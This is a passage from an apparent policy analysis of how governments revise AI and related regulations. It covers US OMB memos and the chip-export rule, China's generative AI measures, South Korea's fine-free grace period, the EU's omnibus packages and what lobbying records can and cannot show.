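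The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finished it. Work that agencies had already completed was safer because, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address actions taken under the order. Trump's order instead directed White House officials to review those actions. One of the most important, a memo on the government's own use of AI, remained in effect for 73 days after the revocation.

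### Two memos on federal AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issues AI memos that bind federal agencies rather than companies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), applies safeguards to a similar group of uses, now called "high-impact".

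| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required |
| Yearly public inventory of AI uses | Required, with exceptions for defence and intelligence | Same |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Required | Required |
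| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Checking for and reducing disparities between demographic groups | Required | No separate duty; assessments and monitoring must consider civil rights |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not listed |
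| Human review on appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Consulting affected communities | Required | Users and the public can send feedback, where appropriate |
| Small, temporary pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, under conditions |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

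Suppose an agency uses AI to decide whether veterans qualify for a benefit. Both memos require the agency to test the system, assess its effects and monitor it. The first also required it to check whether the system made more mistakes for some ethnic groups, and to tell rejected veterans that AI had contributed to the decision. Without that notice, a veteran can still appeal but may not know to question the system.

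Colorado's legislature made nearly the opposite choice by abolishing impact assessments and keeping notices. One likely reason is that companies would have paid for Colorado's assessments and complained about the cost, whereas federal agencies pay for theirs from their own budgets. Colorado and the federal government both removed a specific duty to look for discrimination, which suggests that this duty is vulnerable even when no company has to perform it. The Trump administration's opposition to diversity and equity programmes is enough to explain the federal removal.

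Congress had already written the inventories and the agencies' compliance plans into law, so OMB could not abolish them. This does not explain why testing, impact assessments and the position of chief AI officer, which Executive Order 14110 had created, also survived. The first memo gave the officers a long list of duties for managing risk and promoting equity, but the second puts more emphasis on speeding up adoption.

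The second memo also made it easier for an agency to decide that a listed use was not high-impact. Previously, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, which required a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

The new deadline was 488 days later than the old one, and some agencies still missed it. *FedScoop*, a government technology news site, contacted 28 agencies for its article "AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready." The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact AI uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated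 inventories.

OMB has also added duties. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), based on an order by President Trump, sets requirements for the language models that agencies buy and leaves M-25-21 in place. Executive revision can therefore strengthen or weaken rules, depending on the priorities of whoever is in office.

### Narrowing a rule without editing it

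M-25-21 applies its safeguards only if an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. AI used this way in federal hiring is presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally falls outside the high-impact category. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides the justification for the decision.

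That is plausible if the official does this for every applicant. But if the software recommends 50 of 2,000 applicants and the official reads only those 50 files, nobody has independently reviewed the other 1,950, though an agency might still describe the tool as mere support. California narrowed its rules on automated decisions in a similar way, but it had to rewrite a draft, while the personnel office only had to interpret another office's memo.

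The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the department kept its ban on using AI for improper mass surveillance almost unchanged, but let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

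The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. For high-impact AI, this should preserve M-25-21's conditions. An officer must assess the risks in writing, renew the waiver each year and report it to OMB. But M-25-21 does not ban mass surveillance, so its conditions offer little protection if the officer waives the directive's ban.

### The chip-export rule

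In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, required licences for many exports of advanced chips, and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

Two days before that deadline, BIS told companies in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce the rule. Like the complaints about Colorado's law, BIS's objections were predictions that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier.

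A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, because BIS had not formally repealed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, examined the press release in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The department had replied that the announcement was only the first step towards repeal. GAO agreed that this was true of the repeal, but said the non-enforcement policy was already complete.

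GAO's conclusion does not restore enforcement, but it shows how an agency can end a duty by press release while avoiding, at least for a time, the procedure for repealing it. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of September 2026.

Older licence requirements for exports to China and some other countries remained, although the Trump administration relaxed its policy on some advanced chips in January 2026. A rule requiring more checks on customers in the chip supply chain, which BIS had published one day after the diffusion rule, also remained. The outgoing Biden administration wrote both this rule and the diffusion rule, so a wish to undo its work cannot fully explain why only the diffusion rule was dropped. The diffusion rule affected sales to many friendly countries,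 so it caused more problems for American firms and diplomats.

The Trump administration has also suspended one of its own rules. In September 2025 BIS extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it postponed the rule until November 2026. Executive rules can therefore change quickly even without a new president, and for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

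### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version jointly with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing and using products that serve the public | Services offered to the public; research and internal use excluded |
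| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is accurate and objective | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly; no fixed period for retraining |
| Users' identities | Providers must collect real names | No such requirement |
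| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own; penalties under other laws still apply |
| Politically prohibited content | Banned | Banned |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence or mobilise the public |

These changes, like those to California's draft rules, were not revisions in the strict sense. Some were sensible corrections. The original duty would have made almost every public chatbot unlawful, because no developer could guarantee that a language model's output would always be true. The EU softened its AI literacy duty in much the same way.

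The state's control over political content survived, as did requirements to label synthetic images and video and to register certain algorithms with the regulator. Since then, China has mainly added rules in documents separate from the 2023 text. Detailed labelling requirements took effect in September 2025, the regulator proposed rules for human-like companion chatbots in December 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026.

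### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content. Operators of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must also manage risks and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

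South Korea's National Assembly amended the AI Basic Act in December 2025, before it took effect, mainly to change how the government coordinates and promotes AI. The more important change for companies came from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and said it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

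A grace period keeps every duty in the law but removes much of the reason to comply. Suppose labeling its images costs a company 4 million won a year, and failing to label them carries a 20% chance of a 30-million-won fine. The expected fine is 6 million won, so complying is cheaper. During the grace period the expected fine is zero, so the company saves 4 million won a year by waiting.

The duties on high-impact systems are even less likely to be enforced. A company that neglects them generally faces a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem, and the ministry is unlikely to issue many orders without investigations.

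Some companies will comply anyway because their customers insist on it or they expect fines later. A grace period also has an advantage over the EU's delay, since a system launched during it gains no lasting exemption and must meet the same duties when fines begin. The ministry can meanwhile improve its guidance as companies ask questions. But it granted the grace period without a vote and can extend it the same way. Unlike the court order in Colorado, the grace period depends on the ministry's choice.

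### How far the cases compare with statutes

These cases only weakly support the prediction that executives can revise rules faster than legislatures, because three of the five come from one change of government. They give even less support to the idea that the same provisions are always dropped. The US federal government kept impact assessments while Colorado dropped them, and China kept its strictest controls on content.

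The diffusion rule, the federal hiring safeguards and South Korea's fines all lost force without any change to the relevant text, so a count of amendments would not include them.

Political differences between the countries limit what the intervals can show. In the United States, a new president from the opposing party can cancel earlier orders, so election dates can affect how long orders last. China has no such transfer of power between parties, and its regulators can tighten or relax their demands through private instructions to companies, so the published text is a weaker guide to what companies must do. South Korea's case is partly statutory because the legislature wrote the duties, although a ministry suspended the fines.

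Comparing provisions within one country avoids some of these problems. A future comparison will be possible in the United States, where federal law requires agencies to publish AI compliance plans until 2036, while the testing requirement comes from a memo, M-25-21. The president who takes office in January 2029 could end the testing requirement with a new memo, but would need Congress to end the plans early.

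## How omnibus packages change the legislative process

A US president can replace a predecessor's AI rules with a new memo, but the European Commission cannot change an EU law unless the Parliament and the Council agree. Since 2025 the Commission has sought faster agreement through omnibus packages, which amend several laws at once. These packages often postpone duties that are about to start, and often reach lawmakers without a full impact assessment, the Commission's study of a proposal's likely effects.

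Bundling has a practical justification, because changing one law can make it inconsistent with related laws. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), the main result of the first package, amends four directives. It requires fewer companies to publish sustainability reports, so lawmakers also had to adjust the rules for the auditors who check those reports.

That first package, the closest precedent for the AI Omnibus, changed two laws before most of the companies they covered had to comply. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to publish how they affect people and the environment, and how social and environmental problems affect them. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and to act on what they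 find. The EU signed the CSDDD on 13 June 2024, the same day as the AI Act.

### Stopping the clock

On 26 February 2025 the Commission put forward two separate proposals. According to the Council of the EU, the "stop-the-clock" proposal changed only the dates, and the "content" proposal changed the duties.

The delay to the CSDDD passed in 47 days. On 1 April the Parliament voted by 427 to 221 to use its urgent procedure. The Socialists refused to support the procedure because the other main groups had not agreed a wider deal on the package, according to Agence Europe's *Thursday 3 April, European Parliament to hold emergency vote on first 'omnibus'*. Two days later they backed the delay itself, which passed by 531 votes to 69, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence* (2025). The Council adopted it on 14 April. The first change to the CSDDD took effect 308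 days after the directive was signed, less than half the time it took for the AI Act.

The delay gave companies one more year before the first due diligence duties applied, and gave most companies covered by the CSRD two more years before their first report. For example, a manufacturer with 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million would have had to publish its first report in 2026. The delay moved this to 2028, and the second directive then removed the duty. Without the delay, the manufacturer would have spent 2025 collecting data for a report that lawmakers were about to make voluntary. The trade publication ESG Dive describes the delay as a way to give legislators time to simplify the rules.

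The delay also changed the bargaining over the cuts. Before April 2025, opponents of the cuts could have let the original duties start by blocking any change. Afterwards, most of those duties would have started only in 2028, even if opponents had blocked the second directive. The Socialists' demand for a wider deal therefore makes sense, since a vote for the delay was one of the few things they could trade.

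### What the second directive cut

| Subject | Before the package | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report (CSRD) | Those meeting two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets; also smaller listed companies | Those with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
| Number of companies (CSRD) | Over 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| EU companies with due diligence duties (CSDDD) | Those with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | Those with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |
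| Number of companies, including non-EU ones (CSDDD) | About 6,900 | Roughly 2,000 |
| Climate transition plan (CSDDD) | Required | Not required |
| EU-wide rules on liability to victims (CSDDD) | Yes | None; national law decides |
| Maximum fine (CSDDD) | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| First due diligence duties | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The company counts are estimates. The 50,000 figure comes from *Impact of proposed Omnibus changes on EU legislation* (2025) by LRQA, which sells assessments. The 5,000 figure comes from PRI (2025), a network of investors that opposed some of the cuts. The European Commission's *Corporate sustainability due diligence* gives the original 6,900. The last figure applies a 70% reduction, an estimate that ESG Dive attributes to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

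Lawmakers cut more than the Commission had requested. Commissioner Albuquerque (2025), answering a parliamentary question, put the reduction under the Commission's reporting proposal at about 80%, compared with about 90% in the final text. The Commission had not proposed raising the CSDDD's size thresholds. In November 2025 the Parliament wanted to limit reporting to companies with over 1,750 employees, according to *Sustainability reporting and due diligence* (2025), a press release on the vote. The final compromise set a lower employee threshold but kept the Parliament's turnover threshold.

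The original CSDDD brought companies in by size, starting with those that had over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The second directive kept this first group in scope and exempted the later ones. A phased start may therefore make a law easier to narrow, because lawmakers can exempt a group that the timetable already defines before any company in it has had to comply.

The central duty to identify and address harm and the complaints procedure both survived. But a company may now start with a general survey based on information it can reasonably obtain, and it then investigates in depth only where serious harm seems most likely. If a supplier uses child labour and all other measures fail, the company must suspend the relationship rather than end it.

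Outside checks became weaker. Auditors must still give "limited assurance" on sustainability reports, which roughly means they found no sign of serious error. The EU dropped its plan to develop standards for "reasonable assurance", a more demanding check closer to an audit of financial accounts. Victims can no longer rely on EU-wide liability rules, but they must still be able to get full compensation where national law holds a company liable.

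The Parliament approved these cuts by 428 votes to 218, according to *Trilogue Negotiations on CSRD and CSDDD concluded* (2025) by WPK, the German auditors' chamber. Three times as many members opposed the cuts as had opposed the delay.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates poor administration in EU institutions. Civil society groups complained to her about how the European Commission had prepared the CSDDD cuts, and she examined the case together with urgent proposals on migrant smuggling and farm policy. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), she found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration.

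The Commission's rules normally require an impact assessment for proposals with significant effects and a public consultation of at least twelve weeks. They allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define it. For the sustainability package, the only record of the decision to skip the assessment was an email with no explanation. Most of the people invited to the Commission's meetings in February 2025 represented industry. Other Commission departments normally have ten working days to comment on a draft, or at least 48 hours under the fast-track procedure. For this package they had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening.

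The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and expressly allow exceptions. It argued that Europe's weak competitiveness made the matter urgent, and that companies would soon face demanding duties. It had collected evidence from the original impact assessments, updated cost figures and meetings with interested groups. It also said every department consulted had commented in time, helped by an extra meeting on the Saturday morning.

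The complainants saw a contradiction in this defence. If circumstances had changed enough to justify rewriting the CSDDD, an older assessment supporting a broad scope could not show that a much narrower one was right.

The approaching start dates were a good reason to pass the delay quickly, but a weaker reason to rush the cuts. The Commission could have proposed the delay alone in February 2025 and used the extra time to assess the cuts. It objected that separating the two would have made the process longer and left companies uncertain about which duties to prepare for. Those drawbacks are real, but a twelve-week consultation would have fitted easily into a delay of one or two years.

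The Ombudsman did not judge whether the cuts were justified, and she cannot annul a law. Her farm policy case is the clearest example of why timing matters. Lawmakers adopted the Commission's changes within two months, seven months before the document setting out the evidence appeared.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases on 23 June. By then the Commission had promised to record and explain exceptions, and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. It had also listed grounds for treating a proposal as urgent, including crises, legal deadlines and "political context". The Ombudsman found "political context" too vague and warned that urgent lawmaking could become the norm.

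"Legal deadlines" may matter more for AI rules, because any law with a delayed start contains a deadline. The Commission could cite the approaching date as a reason to amend the law without a full assessment.

### The deforestation regulation

The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation followed a similar sequence outside the omnibus packages. It requires companies that sell products such as coffee, palm oil, beef and wood to show that they do not come from recently deforested land. Larger companies originally had to comply from 30 December 2024.

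In late 2024 lawmakers postponed the regulation by a year. The Parliament tried to add lighter rules for "no-risk" countries but dropped them in negotiations, so the first amendment changed only the dates. A year later lawmakers postponed the regulation again and reduced its duties. Companies further along the supply chain no longer had to file their own due diligence statements, and the regulation no longer covered books and newspapers. This second change was nearly too late. In December 2025 Jones Day's *EU on track to simplify important ESG regulations* (2025) noted that the old duties would still start on 30 December unless the Council approved the text and the EU published it in time.

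The second amendment also ordered the Commission to look for further simplifications by the end of April 2026. On 4 May the Commission decided against reopening the regulation and relied mainly on new guidance, according to Linklaters' *EU EUDR simplification report lands alongside updated guidance and FAQs* (2026). It did propose a delegated act to change the list of products. ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs* lists soluble coffee and some palm oil products among the additions, and leather and retreaded tyres among the exclusions. In *Commission rules out re-opening EUDR but drops leather* (2026), the campaign group Fern welcomed the decision not to reopen the regulation but warned that dropping leather could weaken it.

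EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the product changes to the EU Deforestation Regulation in July. Larger companies must comply from 30 December 2026, and most of the smallest from 30 June 2027, according to BCLP's *Update on the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR)* (2026). At the end of October, the regulation was still expected to start, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

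### Why the AI amendments went first

The Commission had put its AI and GDPR amendments in separate texts, which let lawmakers fast-track the AI text so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). An EU regulation normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, so the AI Omnibus set a period of three days instead.

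The GDPR amendments had no such deadline and are still not law. The lack of a deadline probably explains much of the difference in speed, though opposition to their content also slowed them.

Lawmakers could still have postponed the high-risk duties after 2 August, but the bargaining would have changed because a failure to agree would have kept the duties in force rather than let them start. A company that first sold hiring software in September would have had to comply or break the law. Companies that had already paid to comply would have gained less from a delay, and some might have opposed one that helped their slower competitors.

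A missed deadline would also have hurt supporters of the duties. The standards were still unfinished, so the duties could have started in confusion and strengthened the case for deeper cuts. The side that feared a missed deadline less had more bargaining power as August approached. But the deadline did not affect everything in the text, since the duties for products were not due until August 2027 and the new definitions could have waited.

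### Does bundling weaken laws?

Critics argue that bundling favours cuts because lawmakers have less time to examine each change and cannot easily reject one part. A member of the Parliament might value a delay at 6 points and count a smaller public register as a loss of 4. The member would reject the register change alone but accept both together, for a net gain of 2. If the delay had already passed, as in April 2025, the member could keep it and vote against the register change.

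Unlike the sustainability package, the AI Omnibus combined the delay and the changes to the duties in one text, which gave members less choice. A separate delay would have let lawmakers meet the August deadline and then examine the other changes without that time pressure.

An omnibus package can also help people who want stricter rules. A member who needs the delay may accept a new ban in exchange, and a text that must pass quickly is a good vehicle for one. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cites the two new bans and the AI Office's stronger powers as reasons not to regard the AI Omnibus as a general pause. Without the omnibus, the bans would have needed another amending law, which could have taken years.

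The sustainability package offers less support for this second argument. Its main new protections let smaller companies refuse excessive requests for information from larger ones, which helps businesses rather than the workers or communities they harm. Bundling seems to strengthen the lawmakers who can delay the text, so the result depends on what they want. Sexual deepfakes had caused visible harm shortly before the AI negotiations, but no comparable event led lawmakers to expand the sustainability duties.

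### Does a delay predict cuts?

| Law | First delay | First cuts to the duties | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRD and CSDDD | April 2025 | February 2026 | Delay, then cuts |
| Deforestation regulation | December 2024 | December 2025 | Delay, then a second delay with cuts |
| AI Act | July 2026 | July 2026 | Delay and cuts together |

Delay came before cuts in the first two cases and with them in the third. All three fit the looser rule that delay comes before or with cuts, but so few cases leave a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 100% for how often that rule holds. The true uncertainty is greater because the same Commission president led all three efforts, the same Parliament voted on them, and the same competitiveness campaign was behind much of the pressure.

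The delays also did not necessarily cause the cuts that followed. In the sustainability package, the Commission proposed the delay and the cuts on the same day, so the delay was the first step of an existing plan. For the deforestation regulation, the cuts came only after another year of pressure, and the Commission then declined to reopen the text. The Medical Device Regulation also had two major delays years before the Commission proposed to simplify it.

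If a proposal to change the duties is already pending, a delay is probably a stronger sign that they will be cut. The AI Act's postponed duties for medical devices therefore seem more likely to be cut than those for hiring software, because the Commission has already proposed to stop applying the medical device duties directly.

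## What lobbying records show

Companies lobbied for many of the changes in the omnibus packages, including the sustainability cuts and the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but this does not prove that the lobbying caused the changes. Meeting logs show which lobbyists had access to an official, and spending records show how much an organisation put into lobbying. If a proposal resembles a company's text, the company may have influenced it, but officials may also have got the idea elsewhere.

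Lobbying records alone cannot show that a request caused a change in the law. Suppose officials privately decide in March to delay a duty, and a trade body asks for the delay in April. By May the meeting, the spending and the legal text matching the request will be on record, just as if the trade body had persuaded them. To show cause, a researcher needs to know what the officials would have done without the request. Drafts written before and after it are the closest evidence, but governments seldom publish them.

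### Who usually wins

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied lobbying on 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked lobbyists which issue they had most recently raised with Congress, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), so the sample was not limited to famous disputes. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, according to AlterNet's *The Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*.

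Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy was hard to change, whoever wanted to change it. Money may still matter, because if wealthy interests won the earlier disputes, current law already favours them and they only have to defend it.

*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials were asked to place each group's preferred policy, the final outcome and the fallback (what would have happened without a new law) on a scale from 0 to 100. A group's success is the distance from its preferred policy to the fallback, minus the distance from its preferred policy to the outcome.

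One of the laws concerned tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no new limits (0), which was also the fallback, and environmental groups wanted the strictest limits (100). The outcome was 75. The manufacturers therefore scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Share that gained | 39% | 65% |
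| Share that lost | 44% | 12% |
| Average when groups disagreed strongly | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average when they disagreed less | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average when the Parliament could block the law | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Average when the Parliament was usually only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business did badly mainly because the Commission usually proposed stricter rules and most of its proposals became law. Companies that wanted no change could at best avoid a loss. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by the same researchers, similarly found business no more influential than other interests.

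The AI Omnibus reversed these roles, with the Commission proposing to relax the rules, companies supporting the change, and rights groups defending existing law. If the side that agrees with the Commission usually wins, business should have done much better than in 2008–2010. The older results are therefore a poor reason to assume that AI companies will lose. They also leave out lobbying before the Commission makes a proposal, when it decides whether to reopen a law.

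American research suggests that business does better with agencies than with legislatures. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared over 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules under review by the president's budget office. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

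*Comments that Count* (2026) examined letters from listed companies on corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator was more likely to cite these companies' letters than others, and to make changes that matched their positions, though officials may already have agreed with the companies. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 agency rules and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

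### Spending, meetings and matching text

Much of the published evidence on lobbying over the AI Omnibus comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), they put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* cites the same groups for the figure, so it is not an independent check. The total comes from companies' own declarations and covers lobbying on all digital laws, not just the AI Act.

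The groups also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. Part of the increase may come from better disclosure, because all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists only since late 2023. The analysis gives no figure for Meta's meetings with other parties, so it is unclear whether the company favoured the far right or met more people overall. In one week of December 2025, Meta met four far-right members, and most of the entries for those meetings mentioned the omnibus.

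Comparing lobbyists' requests with the Commission's proposal is more informative. For example, the trade body DigitalEurope asked the Commission to abolish registration of AI systems, while Dot Europe, another trade body, asked it to end registration only for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk class. The Commission later proposed what Dot Europe had requested, so the order of events is at least consistent with influence.

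The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes in the analysis match the positions of large technology companies. The analysis started from the Commission's changes and looked for matching requests, so it cannot show what share of the companies' requests succeeded. If companies made 100 requests and the Commission adopted seven, most of their requests would have failed, even though most of the adopted changes matched a request.

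Some of the matches are also loose. Google asked the German government to let companies refuse requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes unrelated to data protection. Both changes would help companies refuse requests, but on different grounds. The campaign groups themselves conclude that insurers mattered more than technology companies on automated decisions.

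### What each side asked for and got

Requests for a pause became prominent in July 2025. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter in which the heads of companies such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked the EU to postpone the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. In a separate letter, more than 30 heads of startups called the act a "rushed ticking time bomb", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Less than a week after the coalition's letter, over 50 civil society organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the act, in Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

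Requests became more detailed after the Commission made its proposal. The federation of German industry set out its demands in an 11-page paper in February (BDI, 2026). The Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists an unsigned paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, sent to Germany's digital ministry on 26 March. The German internet trade body eco supported replacing companies' duty to train staff in AI with public education.

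German politicians and companies wanted lighter rules for industrial AI in particular. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hannover trade fair to free it from the act's restrictions, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The heads of SAP and Siemens signed a similar appeal, while the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, wanted to keep the same high-risk rules across products, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Testing companies had a commercial reason to oppose lighter rules because they earn money from assessments.

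| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Champions Initiative | Two-year pause for high-risk and general-purpose duties | 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products; no pause for general-purpose models |
| Meta | Pause the whole act | Delay mainly for high-risk duties |
| CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope | Delay until at least 12 months after guidance or standards are ready | Fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
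| BDI | 24 more months for all high-risk duties | 16 and 12 months |
| BDI | Fixed dates instead of a movable deadline | Granted |
| BDI | A separate, faster law for the delay | Refused |
| BDI | Apply the duties for all regulated products through their own product laws | Granted for machinery only |
| BDI | Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Kept, but firms may reuse GDPR work |
| BDI | 12 more months for marking and disclosing synthetic content | Four months, only for marking by systems already on sale |
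| BDI, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe | No registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Kept, with less information |
| Google and ITI, a US trade body | Use of sensitive data to detect bias in all AI systems and models | Granted where strictly necessary |
| eco | No general duty on firms to train staff in AI | Kept, but weaker |
| *Strengthening the EU AI Framework* | Exempt AI systems with effective safeguards from the ban on sexual deepfakes | Largely granted |
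| TÜV Association | The same high-risk rules across products | Kept, except for machinery |
| Signatories of Open Future's letter | No delay and no reopening | Refused |
| Spain and the European Parliament | Ban on sexual deepfakes | Granted |

Businesses got part of what they wanted on most subjects, but rarely all of it. Of BDI's seven requests in the table, lawmakers granted one in full and three in part. They also adopted detailed codes for the types of AI system an assessor may check, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although BDI had opposed such codes as needlessly complex.

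Whether this counts as success depends on what the outcome is compared with. Without the AI Omnibus, the duties for sensitive uses would have started in August 2026. BDI wanted a 24-month delay from that date and got 16 months, which was 16 months more than some other groups wanted. But the Commission had already proposed a delay of up to 16 months, so BDI's later lobbying won no extra time for these uses, only certainty about the date.

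Rights groups lost some public information from registration compared with the 2024 act, but they gained compared with the Commission's proposal because lawmakers restored the registration duty, as Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* notes. Lawmakers also restored the requirement that any use of sensitive data to detect bias be strictly necessary, according to Abreu Advogados. Civil society groups had defended both safeguards.

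The new bans were the clearest win for people who wanted stricter rules. In a European Parliament statement, Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's negotiating mandate. But Agence Europe's report on the deal links the ban to a scandal over people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress others in photographs. Lawmakers might have acted after that scandal even without a campaign, so child-protection groups' success is no better proof of influence than a company's.

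BDI's article on the May deal says that several changes "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". BDI knows what it told lawmakers, but it also has a reason to claim credit, because it needs to show its members that their fees are worth paying. DigitalEurope was less satisfied. It welcomed the machinery exemption but saw a "missed opportunity" for makers of medical technology, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026).

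### Other explanations for the AI Omnibus

The missing standards explain the delay fairly well. In July 2025 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she would decide on a pause by the end of August if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. The law firm King & Spalding reported later that month that the Commission had ruled out a pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay, mainly for the duties on high-risk systems.

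In its letter, the business coalition asked for a pause to both the general-purpose duties and the high-risk duties. The general-purpose duties had a code of practice by July 2025 and started on schedule. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which still lacked standards. This suggests that the companies' influence was not enough by itself to win a pause. The comparison is imperfect, because the general-purpose duties were due to start within weeks, which left almost no time to change the law.

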